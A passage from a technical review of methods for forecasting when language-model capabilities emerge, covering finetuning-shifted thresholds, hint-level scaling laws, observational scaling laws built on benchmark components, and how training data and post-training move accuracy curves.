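Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, finetune the small models on examples of a task instead of measuring them more closely. They found that the skill then appears in weaker models than it does with prompting alone, and in still weaker ones with more examples. They measure how this threshold moves with the number of examples, then extrapolate back to estimate where it would be without finetuning.

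They put pretraining loss L on the horizontal axis and describe the score with a flat line that turns into a sloping one:

$$\text{score} = B + A\,\max\big(E(m) - L,\ 0\big), \qquad E(m) = k\,(\ln m)^{a} + c$$

B is the floor, A the slope and m the number of finetuning examples. E(m) is the loss at which the score starts to rise. When the formula is used to predict the score of a model that only gets a prompt, m is the number of worked examples in that prompt. The formula predicts where the rise begins and isn't meant to predict how high the score will go.

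Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. None of the 3B checkpoints had visibly acquired any of the four skills tested, while the 7B and 13B models acquired all of them by the end of training. The researchers finetuned checkpoints of the 3B model on samples of different sizes and used the larger models only to check the forecast.

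With all the 3B checkpoints, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 nats of the true one on all four tasks. They then left out more and more of the late checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed:

| Task | Compute at which the skill appeared, relative to the largest model in the earliest successful fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
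| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

On GSM8K one forecast between two successful ones narrowly failed, so the exact figures depend partly on luck.

A margin of 0.1 nats is generous. By the loss law used earlier, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 0.1 nats beyond 10²² FLOP. A forecast could therefore count as a success while missing the required compute by nearly a factor of ten, which is more than any of the lead times in the table. Someone who guessed that the skill would appear just beyond the largest available model would probably have come close to passing too. This comparison is rough, because OpenLLaMA's data differ from the data behind that law, and many of the forecasts came much closer than 0.1 nats. Still, the results are better evidence that finetuning shifts the starting point in a regular way than that it can predict a skill far in advance.

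A second test, which didn't depend on that margin, compared two versions of the OpenLLaMA family that its developers had trained on different text. The second version's models began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first version's, with both losses measured on the same text. The method correctly predicted that order from the 3B checkpoints alone.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has checked. All three open Llama 2 models solved less than 0.2% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. By extrapolating from finetuned versions of these models, the team predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion) if Meta kept using the same data.

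The method needs training examples for the skill and many finetuning runs for each forecast. MMLU has no training set, so Snell and colleagues had to finetune on its test questions and score the models on its validation questions. Finetuning can also raise scores without teaching the skill. A model can score 2.6% on GSM8K by always giving the most common answer from the training set, so the full version of the formula includes a separate floor for finetuned models. Snell and colleagues don't know why finetuning moves the starting point, and they think it may help less with skills that combine many others, such as acting as an agent.

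### Borrowing the step from loss to accuracy

Delphi left its small models unchanged and took the missing part of the curve from other developers' models. According to Marin, the forecasts for GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval use the two-step method from the previous section, but fit the two steps on different models.

For GSM8K, the first step predicts the bits per byte of the reference solutions from compute. Bits per byte is the loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, which puts models with different tokenizers on one scale. The team fits this step on the Delphi ladder. They fit the second step, the sigmoid from bits per byte to accuracy, on outside models that already solve some of the problems. The Delphi evaluations include Qwen 3, Llama 2 and 3, OLMo 2 and Marin's 8B model for comparison.

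This adds little cost, because the outside models already exist. But it assumes that a Delphi model and an outside model with the same bits per byte solve equally many problems, even though they learned from different text. If the outside developers used more worked mathematics in training, their models might improve more at predicting reference solutions than at solving new problems, or the reverse. The sigmoid would then be wrong for Delphi, and the small Delphi models couldn't reveal the error because they all score near zero.

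Van Adrichem and colleagues retested the method on ten Delphi models, one per compute budget. When they fitted both steps on the small models alone, the forecast stayed close to zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. When they added eleven outside models, the sigmoid fitted well, but the forecasts were still poor because the first step predicted bits per byte inaccurately. The largest Delphi model is near the steepest part of the sigmoid, where such errors change the predicted score most.

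That retest used a plain power law in compute for the first step. An ordinary loss law also did much worse than the Delphi team's own method at predicting Delphi's pretraining loss, so a better first step might fix the forecast. But van Adrichem and colleagues point out another limitation that a better fit can't remove. The outside models have to be at least as good at the task as the model being forecast, and a developer training the strongest base model yet has no such models to use.

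### Giving the small models hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues propose making the test easier by a controlled amount until the small models score above zero. They call the amount of help the hint level, H, and the original test has H = 0. They give three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a correct worked solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides randomly chosen words. At H = 0.3, the model sees 30% of them.
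- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence every token. Here a logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token, not the transformed accuracy from the earlier fits. The method adds H times the teacher's logits to the model's own and draws the next token from the result.

The worked solutions used for truncation and masking leave out the final answer, since a model could otherwise copy it. Giving models the answer would be useless for forecasting. If they received it with probability H, any two models that score zero on the original test would both score H, and nobody could tell which was closer to learning the skill. A useful hint leaves some of the work to the model, so that better models gain more from it.

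The team found that accuracy rises smoothly with H, even in models that score near zero without help, and that a higher H has much the same effect as more scale. They therefore fit one law to both:

$$S(C,H) = \max\left(F,\ b + \frac{a-b}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}\right)$$

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, or of parameters for families whose compute varies in other ways. F is the floor, and a and b are the upper and lower ends of the sigmoid. The forecast for a larger model is the value of the law at that model's C with H = 0.

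A made-up example shows how the hints help. Take β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 6, with the sigmoid running from 0% to 100%:

| Training compute | H = 0 | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.1% | 1.7% | 26% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 26% | 88% | 99% |

The two small models' scores in the first column don't help with the forecast, but their scores at H = 1 show how much a tenfold increase in compute helps. The 10²⁰ FLOP model's scores at H = 0.5 and H = 1 show how much a hint helps. In this example, a full hint has exactly the same effect as 1,000 times the compute, so the forecast for the unaided 10²³ FLOP model is 26%, the same as the 10²⁰ FLOP model's score with a full hint.

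The forecast depends on that exchange rate staying the same at every scale. The team's measurements support the view that it is roughly constant, but it deviates most where scores are near zero, which is also where the forecaster has to rely on the law most.

The main test used Delphi and GSM8K. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the worked solution in its prompt. The hinted law, fitted to Delphi models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, predicted the 10²³ FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. This is a jump of 1,000 times in compute, far larger than those in the tests of PassUntil and finetuning. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10²² FLOP.

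Accurate forecasts required repeated training runs. When the team refitted the law on nine different sets of small models, the average error was 3.3 points if they averaged several seeds at each compute budget, and 10.2 points if they used only the original seed. Hints reveal small differences between models, including those due to luck in training. Extra seeds take little compute at this scale, since three runs at 10²⁰ FLOP use 0.3% of the target's compute.

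Logit mixing also needs fewer answers than PassUntil in the worst case. For each seed, the team sampled 32 answers to 256 problems at 29 hint levels, or about 240,000 answers. PassUntil could need over 25 million for the same problems if a model kept failing. (The comparison ignores the cost of running the teacher, which is larger than most of the small models.)

For the post-trained families, the team averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. They tested Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on AIME, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects. Across these families and Delphi, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The hinted forecast missed by 3 points on the Qwen2.5 example where the ordinary fit missed by 88.

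Averaging the two forecasts works partly because their errors cancel. On Delphi, the masking forecasts were much too low and the truncation forecasts much too high once the target had more than ten times the compute of the models in the fit. The errors may not cancel on another test. Small models also can't always use a written hint. No Delphi model below 10²² FLOP scored more than 12% under truncation, even when its prompt contained the whole solution except the answer.

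Logit mixing avoids that problem, but its simplest version needs a teacher with the same tokenizer, and most of the post-trained families have no strong outside teacher that meets this requirement. When the team used a larger model from the same family as the teacher, the smaller Qwen2.5 models sometimes scored higher than the larger ones at the same H. The smaller models had smaller gaps between their token logits, so the teacher's logits changed the chosen token more often, which in effect gave those models a bigger hint. Rescaling the teacher's logits mostly fixed this and reduced the forecast error for Qwen2.5-32B from 6.4 points to 4.8, but the team chose the correction after seeing the problem and tried it only on AIME.

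All these forecasts are retrospective, unlike the forecast of Delphi's loss. The team chose the form of the law after looking at scores from whole families, including the large models.

The method needs a correct, readable solution to every problem. GSM8K comes with them, but for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam the team had Claude and GPT models write the solutions and a Claude model remove the answers. Model-written solutions work for predicting when a small family will reach a skill that stronger models already have, but people would have to write the solutions for a skill that no model has. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that for agents, a hint could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish the task, but they haven't tested this.

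Few families are suitable for testing the method. Of the five in the study, only Delphi is a true scaling ladder, so for the other four the team can't separate the law's error from the effects of differences in how the developers trained each size. The team also fitted a new law, with its own six numbers, for every combination of family, test and kind of hint. Every target came from the same family as the models in its fit, so the results don't show that a hinted law fitted on one family can predict another.

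## Applying the curve to families with other data and architectures

Nearly all the forecasts so far were for models in the same family the curve was fitted on. When researchers use a curve to predict another developer's model, different training text seems harder to correct for than a different architecture.

### How the training text moves the curve

Meta made Code Llama by continuing to pretrain its Llama 2 models, mostly on code. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* lists scores for both. At 7 billion parameters, the extra training added 26% to the compute and raised the score on HumanEval, the code-writing test, from 12.8% to 33.5%. It also lowered the score on MMLU from 43.8% to 31.1%, and on HellaSwag from 77.7% to 60.8%. Any curve that rises with compute would have predicted a small gain on all three tests.

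Families trained from scratch on different text differ in the same way. These four models from the same list used nearly equal compute:

| Model | Training text | Training compute (FLOP) | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | general text | 1.40 × 10²² | 71.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-J 6B | the Pile, including some code | 1.46 × 10²² | 67.5% | 11.6% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | many languages | 1.45 × 10²² | 62.0% | 4.9% |
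| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | mostly code | 1.56 × 10²² | 39.3% | 28.7% |

Giving each family its own correction factor for compute doesn't fix this, because a factor that made DeepSeek-Coder fit the curve on HumanEval would make the prediction for HellaSwag even worse.

Training text can also shift a whole curve to the left. Microsoft's Phi-1.5, which was trained on synthetic text, scored 43.9% on MMLU after 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP of training. Llama 2 7B reached the same score with 72 times as much compute, and in the 2022 plots models still scored at chance level at around 10²² FLOP. The comparison somewhat overstates Phi-1.5's advantage, because its figure leaves out the compute used to generate the text. Contamination (test questions that leaked into the training data) may also have raised some of these scores.

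Loss is a better horizontal axis than compute when the models are trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, describes a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities at the same pretraining loss, even if they differ in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer. This fits Du and colleagues' results, in which models of three sizes scored about the same at equal loss.

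Equal loss no longer guarantees equal capability when models are trained on different data. In Snell and colleagues' test, for example, the two versions of OpenLLaMA began to improve on MMLU at different losses. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, so two models can have the same loss even if one is better at predicting code and the other at predicting news.

A curve of accuracy against loss has a reasonable chance of holding for a new architecture trained on the same data. For a model trained on other data, researchers have to refit the curve using models trained on that data. Outsiders rarely have such models, because developers of commercial models seldom share their training text.

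### Parameter counts and mixture-of-experts models

Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Some of its layers consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, and its active parameter count, the number used for each token, determines how much computation each token takes.

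In the formula 6ND, N should be the number of active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active, so using the total would overstate its training compute 23-fold. For Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, with 26 billion total and 4 billion active, the error would be 6.5-fold. In the made-up test from the first section, an error of that size raises the forecast for a model at the midpoint from 57.5% to about 85%.

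The active parameter count gives the right compute, but a mixture-of-experts model doesn't necessarily perform like a dense model with the same number of active parameters. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models as agents that call web services over several steps and have to reuse what the services return. A typical task involves a signed download link that expires after a set time and stops working if a single character changes. Each model tried each of the 33 tasks three times, on a simulated clock.

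Gemma 4 26B-A4B succeeded in 38.4% of its attempts, and the dense 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 succeeded in 37.4%. Gemma 4 E4B, which Wang and colleagues treat as having the same active compute as 26B-A4B, succeeded in 17.2%. In this family, total parameter count therefore predicts success better than active parameter count. But DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active, scored 0%, so neither count correctly ranks models from different developers.

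The same test is a good counterexample to the idea that a capability appears at a fixed size. These are the results for two generations of post-trained Qwen models:

| Qwen 2.5 | Score | Qwen 3.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0% | 4B | 0% |
| 7B | 0% | 9B | 56.6% |
| 32B | 0% | 27B | 64.6% |
| 72B | 23.2% | 397B-A17B | 70.7% |

Wang and colleagues call the rise in Qwen 3.5 a cliff. Qwen 2.5, they write, "climbs gradually instead of jumping".

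The 9B model's score has a standard error of about 9 points if we treat the 33 tasks as the sample, which is sensible because repeated runs usually gave the same result. Noise therefore can't explain the difference between 0% and 56.6%, or why a 9-billion-parameter model did so much better than a 72-billion-parameter model from the previous generation.

It is less clear what appeared between 4B and 9B. The 4B model could call the tools, but it stopped after one or two failed attempts. Every run ended before the test had checked a link or a token, so its score of 0% doesn't show whether it can copy a link correctly. The 9B model tried other tools when one failed and waited when a service was down. If a task needs both persistence and accurate copying, the overall success rate is roughly the product of the rates for each, and a model with no persistence scores zero however well it copies. A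 small improvement in persistence can then produce a large jump in the overall rate.

The study also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Wang and colleagues attribute the cliff to Qwen 3.5's training recipe, which covers both. All the base models they tested scored 0%, largely because a base model hasn't learned the format for calling tools. According to Wang and colleagues, three OpenAI releases share one pretrained base, but they scored 70.7% (GPT-5), 48.5% (GPT-5.1) and 74.7% (GPT-5.2). Post-training alone can therefore change a score on this test by more than 20 points, so the difference between the Qwen generations may have little to do with their pretraining data.

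### Replacing compute with benchmark scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws in 2024 to get around these problems. For the horizontal axis, they use a model's existing scores on standard benchmarks instead of its size, compute or loss. They assume that a few underlying abilities explain most scores and that families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

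The researcher starts with a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Ruan and colleagues used 77 base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K, HumanEval, TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and XWinograd (a similar multilingual test).

Next comes principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many correlated columns in a few numbers. It finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that varies most among those at right angles to it, and so on. Each model gets a value for each of these components:

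$$S_k = \sum_i \gamma_{ki} B_i$$

where Bᵢ is the model's score on benchmark i and γ_ki the weight of that benchmark in component k. The first component alone accounts for nearly 80% of the variance between models, and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second puts more weight on mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

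The 97% is less impressive than it looks because it summarises only eight benchmarks, and scores on most of them rise together. Ruan and colleagues also didn't rescale the benchmarks to have equal spread, so those with a wider range of scores count for more. The remaining 3% could contain almost all the variation in a narrow skill.

The researcher then fits a sigmoid from the three components to the score Y on the skill of interest. When its floor is zero and its ceiling 100%, as in most of the fits, it is

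$$\ln\frac{Y}{1-Y} = \beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha$$

There are four numbers to fit and dozens of models to fit them on, a much better ratio than any single released family offers.

The last step makes the result easier to read. Within one family, the right-hand side of that equation, P, rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so P = w log₁₀C + b. Ruan and colleagues fit w and b on Llama 2 and use them to convert every other model's P into compute:

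$$\log_{10}\bar{C} = \frac{P-b}{w}$$

C̄ is the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match the model in question on that skill.

A small invented example shows what the components add. Family R is the reference, Q is a model from another developer, and the only benchmarks are reading and maths. The first component is 0.8 × reading + 0.6 × maths, and the second is 0.8 × maths − 0.6 × reading.

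| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Reading | Maths | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R small | 10²² | 30% | 10% | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| R medium | 10²³ | 46% | 22% | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| R large | 10²⁴ | 62% | 34% | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Q | 10²³ | 45% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Suppose the skill depends only on the first component, with P = 10S₁ − 7. The predicted scores for family R are then 2%, 12% and 50%. A curve against compute would predict 12% for Q, the same as for the medium R model, but the prediction from Q's benchmark scores is 27%. An R model would need 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP to match Q, about three times the compute Q used.

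Suppose the skill also depends on the second component, with P = 10S₁ + 10S₂ − 6. The predictions for family R don't change, but the prediction for Q rises to 62% and its equivalent compute to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. No amount of data from family R could distinguish the two formulas, because R's second component is the same at every size. The method needs families with different strengths, so adding a code model and a multilingual model to the fit helps more than adding ten more sizes of Llama.

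### Tests on open base models

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it on the weaker models and predicting the stronger ones. They split the models at the compute of Llama 2 7B, 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which left 47 for the fit and 30 for the test. They worked out the components using only the 47 models in the fit.

The main targets were four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. On all four, the forecasts matched the stronger models' results well and had a much lower squared error than a sigmoid fitted to compute, while fits to parameter count had the highest error.

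Ruan and colleagues published the fitted formulas in May 2024, and from these one can work out how sudden each rise is. The midpoints below are in Llama 2-equivalent compute:

| Task | Midpoint (FLOP) | Increase in compute that takes the score from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 4.2 × 10²² | 6-fold |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1.0 × 10²³ | 95-fold |
| Unscrambling words | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 160-fold |
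| Questions in Persian | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 78-fold |

All four could look like jumps if the models were 40 times apart in compute, as some in the 2022 plots are. On this evidence, only subtraction is close to being a jump. The midpoint for Persian is at five times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, so it is extrapolated beyond the Llama 2 models that Meta made.

The original dividing line between weaker and stronger models made the test trivial for the arithmetic tasks, because many of the 47 weaker models already scored close to 100%. Ruan and colleagues therefore lowered the line to a quarter of the compute. They also dropped GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from the benchmarks because it comes close to measuring arithmetic ability directly. Even then, they describe the models in the fit as slightly above random rather than at random, and the previous section showed how much a few successes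 matter. For harder tests, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition problems), they had to raise the line again to get enough models with scores worth fitting.

These results show that the method can follow a rise in scores once some model has begun to improve, but not that it can predict the rise before any model has. This is still useful, because with 21 families some unusual model has often begun to improve early. On subtraction, for example, the published formula gives OPT 13B a score of 0.2% and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B a score of 82%, although the two were trained with about the same compute. A researcher with only the OPT family would have had no rise to fit.

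The strongest evidence comes from models that didn't exist when Ruan and colleagues published the formulas. Four months later, they tested the formulas, without refitting, on 20 newer base models from eight families, a test stricter than most forecasts of emergence have passed. The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, used about 450 times as much compute as the cutoff for the models used in fitting. The predictions held up well on the emergent tasks. They were somewhat off on GSM8K with plain prompting, but still better than predictions based on compute.

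But the formulas use the new model's own benchmark scores. They predict Llama 3.1 405B's score on unscrambling words from its scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and other benchmarks, so someone has to train and test the model first. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, a researcher also has to predict its components from its compute, which requires several sizes of model from the same family and the precautions described in earlier sections. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws don't carry over directly to pretraining decisions.

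The method can still predict scores on an expensive or difficult test from scores on cheap ones, even when the developer hasn't disclosed the compute. Ruan and colleagues also tried it on the agent scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2. For GSM8K, with and without prompts that ask for reasoning steps, 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same predictions as the full set of 47. Their 12-model list for general use has several sizes each of Llama 2, Llama 3, DeepSeek-Coder and Falcon. Randomly chosen models gave much worse predictions, even with 16 or more, which fits with families having different strengths.

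### Benchmarks as a stand-in for capability

"Llama 2-equivalent compute" sounds like a property of a model, but it depends on the skill. Putting the benchmark scores of two of the models into the published formulas gives these values:

| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Equivalent for subtraction | Equivalent for unscrambling words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 1.4 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²² |
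| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 1.6 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁰ |

The last column assumes that both models score near zero on GSM8K. For DeepSeek-Coder, the two equivalents differ by a factor of about 150, so a single efficiency figure for the family would be badly wrong for at least one of these skills.

The weights in the formulas are also odd. In the subtraction formula, the largest weight is on XWinograd, the multilingual pronoun test. Ten more points on XWinograd multiply the odds of a correct subtraction by about 31, while ten more points on Winogrande, a similar test in English, cut the odds by more than half. Resolving pronouns in other languages is unlikely to help a model subtract. The scores are so strongly correlated that the individual weights don't mean much by themselves, but the combination can still predict well for models that resemble those in the fit. There is less reason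 to trust it for a model with an unusual mix of training text.

The forecast also depends on how well the benchmarks cover the skill. For converting written English into the phonetic alphabet, the forecast was reasonable but didn't exactly match the stronger models' trend. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their benchmarks may not cover this skill well. A skill that closely resembles one of the benchmarks is easy to predict but not very interesting, so they removed GSM8K from the benchmarks when forecasting arithmetic. The method is most useful for skills between these extremes, but it's hard to know in advance where a new skill falls.

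Contamination is also a problem, and Ruan and colleagues admit that they don't account for it. Suppose a model scores 10 points higher on HumanEval because it saw some of the questions during training, without being any better at programming. A prediction of 50% from the subtraction formula would then become 88%.

### A separate starting level for each family

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, keep the idea of a few underlying abilities but estimate them together with the effect of scale. Their data cover 285 models in 170 families and 12 benchmarks. Each model's ability on a given skill is

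$$\theta = a_{\text{family}} + \beta_1 \ln N + \beta_2 \ln D + \beta_3 \ln N \ln D$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term a stands for everything the developer did differently, such as choosing better text, and is the same for every size in a family. The β values are the same for all families. The expected score on a benchmark is then

$$g + \frac{1-g}{1+e^{-(\lambda\cdot\theta + b)}}$$

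where g is the chance level, λ gives the weight of each skill on that benchmark, and b sets how hard the benchmark is.

Cai and colleagues use four skills because a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters stopped improving much after four. To make the skills interpretable, they tie each one to a benchmark that measures only that skill: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense, and BIG-Bench Hard for logical and linguistic reasoning.

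Fixing the floor g at the chance level improves on the sigmoid in the 2024 paper, which allowed a floor of at most 20%. Most of the fits put it at zero. Chance on a four-option test is 25%, so these floors are too low unless the scores are rescaled first. The error matters most for weak models, whose scores determine where the curve starts to rise.

The other improvement is that the forecast comes with an interval, which narrows as more is known about the family. Take a four-option test with a weight of 1 on a single skill, and a model whose size and data put it at the midpoint for an average family, 62.5%. In this framework, the starting level varies between families with a standard deviation of 1. If no model from this family has been tested, the score would fall between 34% and 91% for 95% of families. If tests of the family's smaller models have reduced the uncertainty to 0.2, the interval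 shrinks to between 55% and 70%. These numbers are made up and leave out the uncertainty in the other parameters, but they show why a curve applied to an unknown family needs a very wide interval.

Cai and colleagues criticise Ruan and colleagues for giving each combination of family and benchmark its own scaling coefficient, which they say makes the model hard to interpret and leads to poor predictions. The criticism applies mainly to predicting scores from compute. The preregistered formulas predict a new score from benchmark scores and use the same coefficients for every family.

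Sharing the β values across families saves many parameters, but it is only accurate if different training text changes where a family starts and not how fast it improves. The two Llama families allow a rough check. After correcting for guessing, the logit of the MMLU score rises by about 1.5 per tenfold increase in compute from Llama 2 7B to 70B, and by about 2.1 from Code Llama 7B to 70B. On HumanEval the figures are 1.1 and 0.8, a difference within the noise of a 164-question test. The MMLU difference is too large to be noise, so at least in this case the text changed the slope as well as the starting level. Ruan and colleagues saw something similar when they asked models to reason in steps. Phi and DeepSeek-Coder started to benefit earlier than other families, but then improved more slowly.

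The 285 models are spread over 170 families, an average of fewer than two per family. (Cai and colleagues count a base model and its fine-tuned version as separate families because they consider the effect of fine-tuning hard to predict.) Most families therefore contribute little or nothing to the estimate of how performance changes with size, which depends largely on the few families with many sizes.

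### Whether the main component is just size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, makes a more basic objection. Construct validity is a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Kearns argues that the first principal component, which Ruan and colleagues label general capability, is mostly a proxy for model size. Scale affects nearly every benchmark, so the direction in which scores vary most is bound to follow it. Principal component analysis also models all the variation in the scores, including the effects of answer-key errors and contamination, so the components overfit the chosen benchmarks.

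His alternative, the structured capabilities model, explicitly includes model size as a variable. Size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores, with an error term for each benchmark. He fitted this model and both older approaches to results from a public leaderboard, including the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. He reports that his model removes the dominant component and predicts scores on benchmarks not used in the fit more accurately than observational scaling laws do.

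The first half of the objection is not a big problem for forecasting. Ruan and colleagues wanted a substitute for scale that works across families, so they were looking for a component that follows scale within each family. The component also can't be purely a proxy for the number of parameters, because Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, beats the 66-billion-parameter OPT model on MMLU, ARC Challenge, Winogrande, TruthfulQA and HumanEval. Phi is an extreme case, though, and for most families a researcher probably learns much the same thing from the component as from the size.

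The point about measurement error is more serious. An emergence curve for a new family depends on small differences between weak models, and a method that assumes every benchmark score is accurate will treat errors from a leaked test or a faulty answer key as differences in ability. Kearns's model at least allows for such errors, but it can't identify them when they affect several benchmarks at once, as they would if a developer had trained on a collection of public test questions.

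## What post-training does to the curve

Researchers have fitted most of the curves on base models, but nearly everyone uses post-trained models. Post-training doesn't change pretraining compute, so its effects appear as a change in the curve itself. Post-training can make a latent skill usable, add a new skill, teach the format of a test, or get the model to do more computation before it answers.

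A latent skill is a skill the base model has but rarely shows. A model that solves a problem once in 20 tries usually fails on a single attempt, although it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64. Training that makes the successful attempts common moves the midpoint left, because smaller models then show the skill. Adding a new skill also moves the midpoint, much as new pretraining text does, and makes the curve steeper if large models learn more from the same examples. If small models scored at the floor because they didn't know the format, teaching it moves the midpoint left and makes the curve less steep. More computation per answer can raise the ceiling, since some problems take too many steps to solve at once. It also makes the curve steeper if small models can't reason usefully.

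On the made-up four-option test from the first section, these changes look like this:

| | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 28.1% | 57.5% | 86.9% |
| Midpoint moves from 10²³ to 3.2 × 10²² FLOP | 36.9% | 78.1% | 89.3% |
| Slope rises from 3 to 5 | 25.4% | 57.5% | 89.6% |
| Ceiling rises from 90% to 97% | 28.4% | 61.0% | 93.6% |

Someone who tests only the largest model before and after post-training can't tell a shifted midpoint from a steeper slope, because both add about 2.5 points. For the smallest model, the shift adds 9 points, while the steeper slope takes away 3. Real post-training usually combines several of these changes, so measuring its effect on a curve requires testing models of several sizes.

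### Learning the format of the test

Researchers have isolated the format effect better than the others. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines how developers use their knowledge of the kind of question a benchmark contains during training, for example by including instruction data in pretraining. This differs from contamination, in which the model trains on the test questions themselves.

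They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, and split them into models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. They then fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = r + \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N$$

where r is the chance level, C the pretraining compute and c_e the point where scores start to rise. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

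Next they finetuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other exams for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both tests.

A further experiment shows that much of this lead comes from the question format. The standard versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag don't list the options in the prompt. The scorer checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. Scored this way, the newer and older models differed by about a point or less. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as lettered options, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same, so the newer models were better at choosing a letter and probably had no more knowledge.

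Finetuning also moved the point of emergence on MMLU. These figures are for the older models only:

| Finetuning examples | Compute at which scores start to rise | R² of a straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.95 |

A small amount of training on the task lowered the compute needed for emergence 23-fold. Scores that had stayed flat and then risen sharply now rose with compute in nearly a straight line. Scoring the original models with the Brier score didn't remove the sharp rise. The effect of training supports the suspicion that the threshold Du and colleagues found on MMLU was partly the point at which models learn to answer with a letter.

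The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the finetuning data contained about 200 million tokens of maths, enough to teach some mathematics as well as the format. The older models may have caught up by learning a new skill.

A curve fitted on older models that weren't finetuned for the test will place emergence too late for a model whose developer trained it on similar tasks. Pythia, for instance, scored at chance on both tests at every size, but after the same finetuning it followed much the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Finetuning every model equally before fitting makes a curve transfer better between families, but the curve then describes models that have been finetuned this way.

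### The best scores at each level of compute

Outsiders can't finetune every model equally when there are thousands of them, each with its own post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate a capability boundary instead, the score that nearly all post-trained models at a given pretraining compute stay below. They use about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of open-weight models, and about 2,000 that they evaluated themselves, with releases up to March 2026. (The paper's counts of the new models range from 1,346 to 2,400.)

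They fit the boundary with quantile regression. Ordinary regression draws a curve through the middle of the points, while quantile regression leaves a chosen share of them below the curve. It does this by penalising errors unequally. If r is a model's score minus the boundary, the penalty for a 98% boundary is

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 0.98\,r & \text{if the model is above the boundary} \\ 0.02\,|r| & \text{if it is below} \end{cases}$$

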